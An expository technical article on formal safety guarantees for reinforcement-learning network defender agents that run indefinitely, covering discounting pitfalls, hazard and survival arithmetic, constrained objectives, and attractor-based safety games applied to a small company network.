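# Safety guarantees for reinforcement-learning defenders that must hold indefinitely

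## What a defender agent is and what an infinite horizon changes

A defender agent is a program that keeps a system out of states its owner cannot accept while an attacker tries to force the system into them. A learned defender is trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. A safety guarantee for such an agent is a claim about which states it will avoid, together with the reasons for believing the claim. Such guarantees are hard to get for any learned program, and harder when the defender must run indefinitely, because a failure that is very unlikely within an hour may become almost certain over a decade.

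For example, Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, trained a defender for a company network of eight machines: two public web servers, a time server, a database server, an internal web server and three workstations. Every five seconds, the defender reads how many alerts each machine has, whether it is up, and whether anyone has touched a decoy. It then picks one of five actions: isolate a machine, reboot it, increase logging, plant a decoy, or wait. Isolating a machine stops an intruder but also cuts off its users.

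Du and Kiekintveld trace one intrusion through this network. The intruder exploits a flaw in a public web server, which produces a single alert that looks like any other malformed request that morning. The intruder then guesses a weak password on the time server, rewrites a script that runs with administrator rights, collects the database credentials and copies the tables. Meanwhile, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan indistinguishable from reconnaissance. The defender never directly observes whether an intruder controls a machine.

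Their network is an emulation that runs real software, and each episode ends after 100 decisions, or roughly eight minutes. A company's network has to be defended indefinitely, and a defender that makes one decision every five seconds makes 17,280 a day.

### The decision problem

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states the system can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ is the set of possible rewards, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend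 only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total weighted reward when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. A network defender sees alerts rather than the true state, so a partially observable Markov decision process models its situation more accurately. This model adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation given the state and action.

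In this model the environment includes everything except the defender, and so the attacker is a part of the scenery. That is acceptable if the attacker follows a fixed script, as the attackers in most cyber training environments do. An attacker who responds to the defender calls for a second decision-maker. A two-player zero-sum Markov game gives the attacker its own set of actions $B$, lets the next state depend on both choices through $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$, and pays the attacker exactly what the defender loses. The defender then looks for the policy with the best worst case,

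$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu} J(\pi, \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the attacker's policy and $J$ is whatever measure of long-run reward the designer has chosen. Real network defence is not quite zero-sum. The defender also pays for disrupting its own users, and an intruder may gain nothing from that. But the assumption errs on the safe side: if the attacker wants something else, the defender does at least as well as the worst case, provided the model has the system and the attacker's possible actions right.

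In "deep" reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, the value function or both. The alternative, a table with one entry per state, is feasible only for tiny systems. CAGE 2, a simulated 13-machine company network that many researchers use as a benchmark, gives the defender 52 bits of information at each step. That allows about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ different inputs, although the simulator can never produce many of them. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained their CAGE 2 agents for only 2.5 million steps. When an input never came up in training, the network extrapolates from inputs that did. The extrapolation is often good, which is why the method works, but it can also be badly wrong, and the training procedure does not identify the inputs for which it is. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), in *The Path To Autonomous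 Cyber Defense*, note that learned agents often fail at a task they have mastered when the surroundings change only slightly, and that many researchers test agents in the same environment they trained them in.

### Four ways to add up reward over time

The designer still has to choose $J$. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}$ the expected value over all randomness in the play. Four choices are common.

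A finite-horizon objective adds up the rewards of the first $H$ steps and ignores the rest:

$$J_H = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big].$$

A discounted objective counts every step but shrinks the later ones, with $\gamma < 1$:

$$J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\Big].$$

An average-reward objective measures the long-run reward per step:

$$J_{\text{avg}} = \liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

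An undiscounted infinite-horizon objective adds up everything at full weight, if the sum settles:

$$J_{\text{tot}} = \lim_{T \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

Applying all four to the same pair of defenders shows that the differences are more than technical. Suppose the reward is $-1$ the first time a defender enters a forbidden state (its first violation) and 0 at every other step. Defender A always has its first violation at step 1,001. Defender B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation at the first step, and if it avoids one there, it never has one.

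| Objective | Defender A | Defender B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon, $H = 100$ | 0 | −0.0001 | A |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.99$ | −0.00004 | −0.0001 | A |
| Average reward | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Undiscounted | −1 | −0.0001 | B |

B is the better choice for anyone who needs lasting protection, but only the undiscounted objective ranks it first. With this reward, a defender's undiscounted value is minus the probability that it ever suffers a violation. The table uses ordinary settings. Bates and colleagues fixed their episodes at 100 steps. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used a discount factor of 0.99 in training, and its defenders checked for new events every 30 seconds. At that pace, defender A breaks down after eight hours and twenty minutes, and a breach one day ahead has a weight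 of less than one in a trillion. A discount factor closer to 1 would rank B above A, but for any fixed factor below 1, a defender that fails late enough would still rank above B.

The violation does not affect the average-reward objective here because a single loss averaged over infinitely many steps is zero. Giving a reward of $-1$ at every step from the violation onwards, as if the damage were permanent, fixes this. The average then equals minus the probability of ever failing, so this objective also ranks B higher. But the same change makes the undiscounted sum minus infinity for any defender with any chance of failure, so the sum can no longer rank such defenders. Even under the original reward, the undiscounted sum cannot distinguish between policies that all eventually fail, because each scores $-1$ whether it lasts a minute or a century.

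Hicks and colleagues give two practical reasons why designers still use episodes. Returns stay finite, and each reset brings the agent back to states it needs to practise. Designers also use discounting because, when $\gamma < 1$, each pass of the usual update multiplies the error in the value estimate by at most $\gamma$, so repeated passes converge. This argument fails when $\gamma = 1$. But Hicks and colleagues warn that operational networks do not reset, and that a bounded horizon biases agents towards short-term wins. They recommend that designers justify the horizon for each problem and consider an open-ended one where intruders may lie dormant for months or years.

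Discounting does not always do this damage. In *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2022) study a controller that must reach a target without leaving a permitted region, against the worst possible disturbance. They use an infinite horizon because nobody can say in advance how many steps will be enough for a complex or uncertain system. Their value function takes the worst safety margin along the path rather than a sum of rewards, and only its sign matters. Multiplying a margin by a positive discount does not change its sign, so for any discount factor between 0 and 1, the states with positive value are exactly those from which the controller can succeed.

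The result is more sensitive to error in the pure defence task, which has no target to reach. The value is exactly 0 in states from which the controller can stay safe forever and negative in all others, but a violation far in the future makes it only slightly negative. An exact calculation can still distinguish such a state from a safe one, but a neural network with a small error may not.

### One success against all of them

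Let $U$ be the set of forbidden states. The defender succeeds if $s_t \notin U$ for every $t$, and the attacker succeeds if $s_t \in U$ for some $t$. The attacker needs only one success and can choose when to attempt it. A defender with a finite horizon only has to last until the final step, but with an infinite horizon, failure is eventually certain if the hazard (the chance of a violation at a given step, if none has happened before) stays above some fixed positive level. Bates and colleagues also point out that no state of a network counts as final victory for the defender. In the experiments of Nyberg and colleagues, the defender could not end the attack permanently, because the intruder started from a machine that the defender could neither see nor act on due to a configuration mistake.

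The asymmetry is real, but people tend to state it too broadly. The intruder in Du and Kiekintveld's trace needed a web server, then a password, then administrator rights, then credentials, and only then the data. Isolating the first web server early would have stopped the whole sequence. Until the last step, the intruder needs every move to work, so the defender needs only one good intervention. How many chances the defender gets depends on which states the owner includes in $U$. If $U$ contains every state in which an intruder controls any machine, the first compromise is already a failure. If it contains only the states in which customer records have left the network, the defender has several chances, and a reboot can undo some of its earlier lapses. Du and Kiekintveld take the second view. They assume that the intruder already has a foothold and ask the defender to contain it before the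 data leave.

The defender cannot prevent breaches by simply shutting down the network, because the network exists to serve its users. A useful requirement must therefore forbid breaches and also limit disruption, two goals that conflict whenever there is a false alarm.

### Where learned defenders stand today

This problem arises in several fields besides network defence. In control engineering, the attacker may be a pursuing vehicle or just a way to represent wind and modelling error. The methods of Li and colleagues also give the set of positions from which one aircraft could collide with another. Developers of language models face a related task when they train a model to refuse harmful requests while users search for wordings that get past the refusal. In that setting, the forbidden event is a harmful answer, and the requests have no planned end.

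In cyber defence, research is far ahead of use. Oesch and colleagues wrote in 2024 that autonomous cyber agents were "still not used in practice". *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes the defence-funded work on deep reinforcement learning as a demonstration of "generation-after-next" concepts for military platforms. The September 2026 trial by Nyberg and colleagues covered 37 virtual machines for two hours at a time, and they found no comparable trial as large. Their learned defenders could shut machines down or cut them off from parts of the network. Five people with experience in log analysis did the same job at lower total cost, mainly because they ignored more false alarms. The researchers judge their approach "still far from being practical to a real organization".

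Armed forces have begun to put AI agents on live networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that agents now work alongside staff on the US Army's part of the military network, and quotes the commanding general: "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop." The Army's Project Griffin aims to develop agents that respond to intrusions on their own, within limits that operators set. Harper's *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (2026) puts the value of this pilot at $2.6 million. Neither article says these agents were trained by reinforcement learning. One contractor mentions connecting them to existing tools through MCP, a protocol that links language models to other software, which suggests a different technology. The Army's progress is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement-learning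 defenders.

### A guarantee and a good test score

If a learned defender beat the human operators in such a trial, that would be evidence in its favour but not a guarantee. Bates and colleagues ran each of their trained policies for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. An average over those runs measures how the policy performed against one scripted attacker on one simulated network for 100 steps, but not how it would perform after that.

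The average also depends on what the simulator counts. Bates and colleagues found that an attacker can take over a machine and the defender can restore it within a single step, before the simulator computes the reward. The usual score then records no breach, even though the intruder may have had time to copy a password from the machine. Bates and colleagues now score the largest number of machines the attacker controls at any point within the step.

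A guarantee consists of a claim, the assumptions under which it holds, and an argument that derives the claim from those assumptions. The main theorem of Li and colleagues is an example. The claim is that the sign of their value function identifies every state from which the controller can reach its target safely against any disturbance. The assumptions include a known rule for how the system moves, with no randomness beyond the disturbance, and fixed limits on what the controller and the disturbance can do. The argument is a mathematical proof that covers the exact value function. For the neural network that approximates this function in larger problems, Li and colleagues offer experiments and upper and lower bounds on the learned values.

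Bates and colleagues are sceptical of assurances that rest on a model, because attackers change, models go out of date, and the proofs then no longer apply. They see it as an advantage that reinforcement learning needs no explicit model of the network or the attacker. The worry is sound, but the conclusion seems too quick, because a policy trained in a simulator depends on that simulator's network and attacker at least as much as a proof depends on its model. The proof's assumptions are also written down, so an operator can check them against the network and notice when one stops being true.

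## Writing down what the guarantee must say

A safety claim has to fix how much risk is acceptable and over what time, and multiplication links the two. Let $h_t$ be the hazard at step $t$. The probability of getting through the first $T$ steps without a violation is

$$S_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t).$$

The steps need not be independent, because each factor is conditional on survival up to that step. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) scores a learning agent by the same product. The agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and it aims to maximise the product of these payoffs.

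The hazard also depends on what the attacker does, so in a guarantee $h_t$ must be an upper bound on the hazard for every attacker the claim covers and after every history without a violation. The product is then a lower bound on the chance of survival.

### Small hazards over long runs

If the hazard is 0.0001 at every step, the defender survives 10,000 steps with probability $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or 36.8%, and 100,000 steps with probability 0.0045%. At one decision every five seconds, as in Du and Kiekintveld's network, 10,000 steps take about 14 hours and 100,000 take just under six days.

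A defender that keeps improving may have a falling hazard, but its chance of never failing can still be zero. If $h_t = 1/(t+1)$, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Neighbouring terms cancel, which leaves $S_T = 1/(T+1)$, and this tends to zero. After a million steps the hazard is about one in a million, and so is the chance of having survived that long. If $h_t = 1/(t+1)^2$, the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and the product is $(T+2)/(2(T+1))$. A quarter of all runs fail at the first step, but the product tends to one half, so half of all runs never fail.

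When every $h_t$ is below 1, survival forever has positive probability exactly when the hazards have a finite sum. One direction follows from the inequality $1 - h \le e^{-h}$, which gives

$$S_T \le \exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big),$$

so an infinite sum drives survival to zero. For the other direction, suppose the sum is finite. From some step onwards, the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2. The product of the remaining factors is at least 1 minus that sum, so it stays above 1/2. Only finitely many factors come before that step and all of them are positive, so the whole product is positive too.

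The same formula turns an owner's target into a hazard. Suppose the owner wants a 99% chance of ten years without a violation, and the defender makes one decision a minute. Ten years contain about 5.26 million minutes, so a constant hazard has to satisfy

$$h \le \frac{-\ln 0.99}{5.26 \times 10^6} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-9}.$$

A defender that decides every five seconds needs a per-step hazard of $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ to meet the same target. This figure is lower only because the same yearly risk is spread over twelve times as many steps, so a per-step hazard can't be interpreted without the step length.

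### When failure is certain

Owners rarely know the hazard at each step, but a much weaker fact is enough to rule out survival forever. Suppose there are a number $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, from every safe state, a violation occurs within the next $k$ steps with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Divide the run into blocks of $k$ steps. The defender survives the first block with probability at most $1 - \varepsilon$. If it survives, it is still in some safe state, so the same limit applies to the second block, and so on. After $n$ blocks,

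$$S_{nk} \le (1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, prove this for systems whose states may vary continuously.

In a system with finitely many states, where defender and attacker both follow fixed policies, the condition holds if a violation is possible from every safe state. Each safe state then has a shortest route to a violation. The length of the longest of these routes gives $k$, and the probability of the least likely one gives $\varepsilon$. An attacker who chooses actions freely needs only a plan from each safe state that causes a violation within $k$ steps with probability at least $\varepsilon$. If one attempt fails, the attacker starts the next from the system's current state.

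Ehlers, Moarref and Topcu (2016), in *Risk-Averse ω-regular Markov Decision Process Control*, describe a robot that patrols a grid of 70 by 40 cells. Each attempt to turn fails with probability 0.2, and the robot then carries straight on. From any cell, 35 failed turns in a row are enough to take it into a wall, so under any policy the chance of a crash within 35 steps is at least $0.2^{35}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-25}$. Every policy therefore crashes eventually with certainty, and maximising the chance of never crashing does not distinguish between policies. But if the true risk were as low as this bound, the robot would on average run for many times the present age of the universe before crashing, even at a million steps a second.

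Lasting survival requires a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Tkachev and Abate call such a set absorbing. They prove that if the safe region is closed and bounded and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state, the chance of surviving forever is zero from every starting state unless the region contains an absorbing set. A fixed defender in such a system therefore has a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard is exactly zero in some states, however low it is elsewhere.

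This makes claims about all time sensitive to what the model leaves out. Tkachev and Abate take a system that can stay safe forever and add a small chance $\delta$ at each step that the state jumps to a random place, which may lie outside the safe region. By their measure, this changes the one-step behaviour by at most $2\delta$, yet the chance of surviving forever drops to zero from every start, however small $\delta$ is. For a network, such a jump might be a compromised software update. If the model gives that event probability zero, it can lead to a claim of perfect safety for a network that is certain to fail eventually.

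### How discounting favours a doomed policy

Discounting ranked defender A above defender B even though A was certain to fail. The bias is stronger when the doomed policy also earns more until it fails. Suppose a risky policy earns 1 per step until its first violation and nothing afterwards, with a constant hazard of 0.001. A cautious policy earns only 0.9 per step but never has a violation. Their discounted values are

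$$V_{\text{risky}} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.999\,\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{cautious}} = \frac{0.9}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the risky policy is worth about 91.0 and the cautious one 90, so the optimiser selects the risky one. At one decision every five seconds, the risky policy has about a 3 in 100 million chance of lasting a day. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the risky policy is worth about 500 and the cautious one 900, so the optimiser selects the cautious one.

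But even at $\gamma = 0.999$, a policy that earns 1 per step with a hazard of 0.0001 is worth about 909, which again beats the cautious policy, even though that hazard left a 0.0045% chance of surviving six days. For any $\gamma$ below 1, a policy that earns 1 per step beats the cautious one if its hazard is below $(1-\gamma)/(9\gamma)$.

This is less surprising under the interpretation in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where $\gamma$ is the probability that the episode continues after each step and $1-\gamma$ is the probability that it ends there. An episode then lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which is 100 steps at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. If an episode ends at random after 100 steps on average, the risky policy has only about a 9% chance of a violation before the end, and its 11% higher reward per step more than makes up for this.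 A designer who uses 0.99 with five-second decisions is in effect training a defender for episodes that last eight minutes on average.

Discounting can also underestimate risk. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) notes that discounted risk never exceeds the true risk. With a discount factor of 0.99, the risky policy has a discounted risk of 0.09 but a true risk of 1. The paper suggests that the algorithm can keep both estimates for each state. It would learn from the discounted one and check the undiscounted one against the limit.

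Discounting can also lead an agent never to finish its task. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), an agent is five moves from its goal. The moves cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while going round in circles costs 1 per move. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and circling forever has infinite cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and circling forever costs 10, so the best policy never reaches the goal. With a factor of 0.95, the best policy does reach it.

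Designers often add a large penalty for violations, but no finite penalty works for every hazard. In the first example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 11 is enough to put the cautious policy ahead. A policy that earns 1 per step with a hazard of 0.00001 is also certain to fail eventually, but the penalty must exceed about 9,900 to put the cautious policy ahead of it.

*The Oversight Game* (2025), which models an AI agent that can ask a human for oversight at a cost, gives a condition under which a finite penalty works. The condition is that every policy that is not perfectly safe has at least some fixed probability $\eta > 0$ of a violation. A penalty above $(c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}})/((1-\gamma)\eta)$ then makes every optimal policy safe, where the two $c$ terms are the costs of asking and overseeing. This condition is demanding, because no such $\eta$ exists if unsafe policies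 can have violation probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. The formula also assumes that a violation incurs the full penalty however late it occurs, so it does not hold if the designer discounts the penalty like any other reward.

### Five claims in order of strength

The designer can instead state the safety requirement separately from the reward. As before, $U$ is the set of forbidden states. The designer assigns a cost $c_t$ at each step $t$, such as 1 whenever the system is in $U$.

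| Claim | In symbols | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| No violation on any run | $s_t \notin U$ for every $t$, on every possible run | Nothing, if the assumptions hold |
| Violation with probability zero | $\Pr(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) = 0$ | Runs that are conceivable but have probability zero |
| A probability bound for all time | $\Pr(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$ | Failure at any time, on a share $\delta$ of runs |
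| A bound for a stated period | $\Pr(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \delta$ | The same within the period, and anything after it |
| A bound on expected or average cost | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big] \le \xi$, or a long-run average | Repeated violations, and disastrous single runs |

The first two claims are equivalent in a system with finitely many states and actions. A violation happens at a definite step, so any possible run into $U$ gets there along a finite path that has positive probability. If violation has probability zero, no such path exists, so no run can contain a violation. The two claims can differ when quantities vary continuously, or when the requirement is a duty without a deadline. For example, a defender that keeps rebooting a failed server, with an even chance of success each time, will restore it with probability 1, even though an endless series of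 failures is possible.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as a violation probability of exactly zero over an infinite horizon. The method achieves this by allowing only actions for which every possible next state is one from which the agent can remain safe forever.

The third claim limits the total risk over the whole future. *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction* (2019) computes this total by adding up the probabilities of all finite paths from a starting state to a failure. With $\delta$ at 1%, the hazards may add up to only about 0.01 over the defender's whole life, so a defender that uses half of this total in its first week has only the other half left for the rest of its life. Whether an action is acceptable therefore depends on past risks as well as the present state.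 An algorithm in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) tracks these past risks. For each past decision, it calculates how much the choice raised the lowest achievable probability of failure, weights that increase by the probability of the history up to that point, and adds up the results.

Even a guarantee with a large $\delta$ requires some set of states where safety is certain. Under Tkachev and Abate's conditions, even a 1% chance of staying safe forever requires an absorbing set, which is a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it enters. In a finite system with fixed policies, $\delta$ covers only the risk of a violation before the defender reaches that set.

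The fourth claim is the strongest one available when the hazard never reaches zero and does not fall fast enough. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses it for robots that must avoid collisions during an episode of fixed length. The claim also suits proofs whose bound on failure grows with time. An operator can renew it when the period ends, but repeated renewals do not guarantee safety for all time. If each year has only a 99% guarantee, the guarantee falls to 90% over ten years, 37% over a century, and zero over all time.

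Operators can also renew such a claim continuously. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) requires that, at every moment, the expected probability of staying safe over the window ahead be at least $1-\epsilon$. This expectation averages over the states the system might be in by then, so it can meet the bound even if the system is likely to fail from some of those states. An operator who can observe the state should therefore check the actual system before renewing. Ehlers and colleagues renew the claim each time the robot completes a task instead of at fixed times. Since their robot eventually crashes under every policy, they choose the policy that maximises the probability of getting from each goal to the next.

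A guarantee that comes from data also has a confidence level, which can likewise decline over time. Mestres and colleagues prove that, during training, the policy stays within a small margin of its safety constraint for $K$ updates with probability at least $1 - K\bar{\delta}$. The number of trial runs required per update grows only with the logarithm of $1/\bar{\delta}$, so a designer who knows $K$ in advance can choose a very small $\bar{\delta}$ without needing many more runs. But if training never stops, no fixed $\bar{\delta}$ is small enough, because the bound eventually falls to zero. The designer would have to shrink $\bar{\delta}$ over successive updates fast enough that its values have a finite sum, as with the hazards.

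### What an average permits

The standard framework for the fifth claim is the constrained Markov decision process. Ghavamzadeh, Duenez-Guzman and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a Markov decision process with added limits on expected cumulative costs. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the reward. An algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and train as usual. They also point out that such constraints concern only "averaged" safety.

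How much danger an average permits depends on the budget. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a tolerated rate of dangerous actions into a discounted budget. A rate of 10% with a discount factor of 0.99 gives $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. A policy that takes a dangerous action at one step in ten meets this budget, but so does a policy that is dangerous at every step on a tenth of its runs and harmless on the rest. A third policy is harmless for 230 steps, or about 19 minutes at five seconds a step, and then dangerous at every step forever. It also meets the budget, because its dangerous steps add up to only 9.9 after discounting.

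An expected-cost limit can still bound the probability of a violation over a stated period if the budget is small enough. Wachi and colleagues give the argument for undiscounted costs. The probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of steps in violation, so a budget of 0.01 guarantees at least a 99% chance of none. With discounting, a violation at step $T$ counts for only $\gamma^T$, so keeping the probability of a violation within $T$ steps to at most $\delta$ requires a budget of $\delta\gamma^T$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a period of 1,000 steps (83 minutes in the example network) needs a budget of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. Conversely, a guaranteed 99% chance of no violation limits the expected cost, because at most 1% of runs contain a violation. The ranking of the last two claims therefore assumes ordinary budgets and is not logically necessary.

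Guarantees on long-run averages are weaker still. A defender that has a violation at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and recovers each time, has infinitely many violations, but its average number of violations per step goes to zero. If the damage is permanent, a hazard of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$ makes failure certain, even though the average hazard per step also goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore aim to minimise the total chance of catastrophe during learning, not the average.

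According to Wachi and colleagues, the main open-source libraries mostly implement methods for two of the weaker claims: that expected cumulative cost stays within a budget, or that cumulative cost does so with probability 1. The second claim rules out disastrous single runs, but it can still permit violations on every run unless the budget is zero. Oh and colleagues object that the constrained framework "can still permit rare but catastrophic failures". This objection seems decisive for the defence of a network whose data an intruder needs to copy only once. Average cost is better suited to harms the owner can repair, such as a few minutes of downtime.

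### Keeping the system in use

A defender could satisfy all five claims by cutting off every machine, so the requirement also needs an availability clause that states what service the system must keep providing.

Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that nothing bad happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually does. Ehlers and colleagues give their robot a liveness duty to visit the left and right ends of the grid infinitely often. This describes a patrol concisely but sets no limit on the time between visits. They leave the limit out on purpose, because a deadline would force the robot to trade the length of its rounds against the risk of a crash. The same clause would be too weak for a network, because a web server could satisfy it while answering one request this year, another in ten years and a third in a hundred.

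The owner can add a deadline, such as "no public server is unreachable for more than ten minutes at a stretch". A breach of this rule happens at a definite moment, so the rule is formally a safety requirement. The designer adds a counter for the length of the outage to the state and puts every state whose count exceeds the limit into $U$. The arithmetic above then applies to outages too. If the chance of an eleven-minute power cut within the next year never falls below some fixed positive level, a breach is certain eventually, and the owner can only ask for a bound on the chance of a breach over a stated period.

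The alternative is a limit on average downtime, which suits short outages because users can come back. Many owners will want both, since an average of 99.5% uptime over a year still permits a single outage of almost two days.

The availability clause also has to hold against the attacker. If a port scan alone makes the defender isolate the web server, anyone can take the website offline by scanning the server.

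The owner of an eight-machine network might begin with the following requirement. The defender starts in a state where no intruder controls the database server, and the attacker can use any action on a specified list. With probability at least 99% over the next 365 days, no customer records leave the network and neither public web server is unreachable for more than ten minutes at a stretch. Average downtime stays below 0.5%. The operator may renew the claim for another year only after checking that the starting condition still holds and that the network still matches the model. At one decision every five seconds, the defender makes 6.3 million decisions in a year, so the combined hazard of a data leak or a long outage must average no more than about 1.6 in a billion per decision.

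## Checking whether a lasting defence exists

No training method helps if the attacker can cause a violation from the starting state whatever the defender does. Before anyone trains a defender, a computer can check whether this is the case, provided the system has finitely many states and known rules. The check takes finitely many steps, even though it covers unlimited time.

### The safety game

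The designer first turns the system into a two-player game on a graph. Each node is a position, which records the system's state and whose turn it is. Each edge is a move that player can make. Every position has at least one move, so the play never ends. The defender wins if the play never enters the set $U$ of forbidden positions, and otherwise the attacker wins.

The computation works backwards from $U$. It starts with $A_0 = U$, and each pass forms $A_{k+1}$ by adding to $A_k$

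- every attacker position with at least one move into $A_k$, and
- every defender position whose moves all lead into $A_k$.

The tests for attacker and defender positions differ because the attacker needs only one route to a violation, while the defender loses only if every option fails. The computation stops when a pass adds no new positions. The positions collected by then form the attractor, and the rest form the defender's winning region $W$.

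Suppose the play is in $W$. If it is the attacker's turn, every move stays in $W$, because if even one move led into the attractor, the current position would be in the attractor too. If it is the defender's turn, at least one move stays in $W$, because the current position would be in the attractor if every move led there. A defender that always picks a move that stays in $W$ keeps the play there forever.

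Suppose instead that play is at a position that entered the attractor on pass $k$. On the attacker's turn, at least one move leads to a position that entered on an earlier pass. On the defender's turn, every move does. If the attacker always chooses such a move, the pass number falls with each move and play reaches $U$ within $k$ moves. So exactly one player can force a win from each position, a property called determinacy. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves it this way for finite graphs.

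Because the game is determined, finding the starting position in the attractor proves that no defender can meet the requirement. The owner then has to change the system or the requirement. A failed training run doesn't prove this, because a better training method might have succeeded.

Each pass except the last adds at least one position, so a game with $n$ positions needs at most $n + 1$ passes. According to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), the running time can be linear in the number of moves in the graph. The unlimited horizon requires no extra computation, because the defender only has to stay in $W$ at each move. When the defender plays this way, $W$ is an absorbing set of the kind that Tkachev and Abate showed is necessary for lasting survival.

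### A network of five machines

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, solved such a game for a small company network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database server and a backup server. Six one-way links determine where an intruder can spread. One is a forgotten VPN connection from the gateway to the workstation, which bypasses the web server.

Each machine is clean, compromised (the attacker controls it and the defender does not know), detected (the attacker controls it and the defender knows), isolated by the defender, or destroyed (the attacker has taken it offline). The players take turns, each taking one action on one machine. The defender can monitor a machine to reveal the attacker, isolate it, restore an isolated machine to clean status, fix a destroyed one, or do nothing. The attacker can spread to a clean machine along a link from one it controls,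 destroy a machine it controls, or do nothing. At the start, the attacker controls only the gateway.

The safety rule requires that the database and backup servers are never both compromised, detected or destroyed at the same time, and that at least three machines are always active, meaning neither isolated nor destroyed. The attacker may choose Destroy at most twice in the whole play.

Five machines with five statuses give $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. A position also records whose turn it is (2 options), how things stand with the safety rule (6) and how many Destroy actions the attacker has used (4), which gives

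$$3{,}125 \times 2 \times 6 \times 4 = 150{,}000$$

positions. Of these, 100,000 are in $U$ from the outset. That number says little about the network, because four of the six settings for the safety rule mean that someone has already broken it, and many of the listed combinations can never occur in play.

The first four passes added 19,238, 6,392, 256 and 384 positions to the attractor, and the fifth added none. The attractor then had 126,270 positions and the winning region had 23,730, including the starting position. Hsain and Almuhammadi therefore certify the network as defensible. The relevant horizon can be short. Because only four passes added positions in this game, any position from which the attacker cannot force a violation within four moves is safe forever.

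A position from one of their variants shows how the attractor grows. In this variant, an intruder can spread between any two of the gateway, web server, workstation and database server, but can reach the backup server only from the database server. Suppose the attacker holds the gateway and has used its two Destroy actions, one on the web server and one on the workstation, while the database and backup servers are clean. On its turn, the attacker takes the database server. Only three machines are active, so the defender cannot isolate any of them without breaking the second part of the rule. Any other action leaves the attacker in control of the database server, and it takes the backup server next. The attractor is computed backwards, so the position from which the attacker takes the backup server enters on the first pass, the defender's position on the second, and the starting position on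 the third.

### Five positive verdicts

Hsain and Almuhammadi solved the game for the original network and four altered versions and found all five defensible. They then trained two learners against each other in each version, allowing both only moves that stay in the winning region. A higher share of clean machines raised the defender's reward and lowered the attacker's. The last column of the table gives the average share of clean machines over the final 200 of 3,000 training episodes, across ten runs.

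| Version | Positions in the winning region | Machines clean under adaptive play |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 23,730 | 53.9% |
| Densely linked (13 links instead of 6) | 23,310 | 22.7% |
| No limit on Destroy | 20,526 | 47.5% |
| Two active machines are enough | 33,966 | 77.9% |
| VPN bypass removed | 23,858 | 80.7% |

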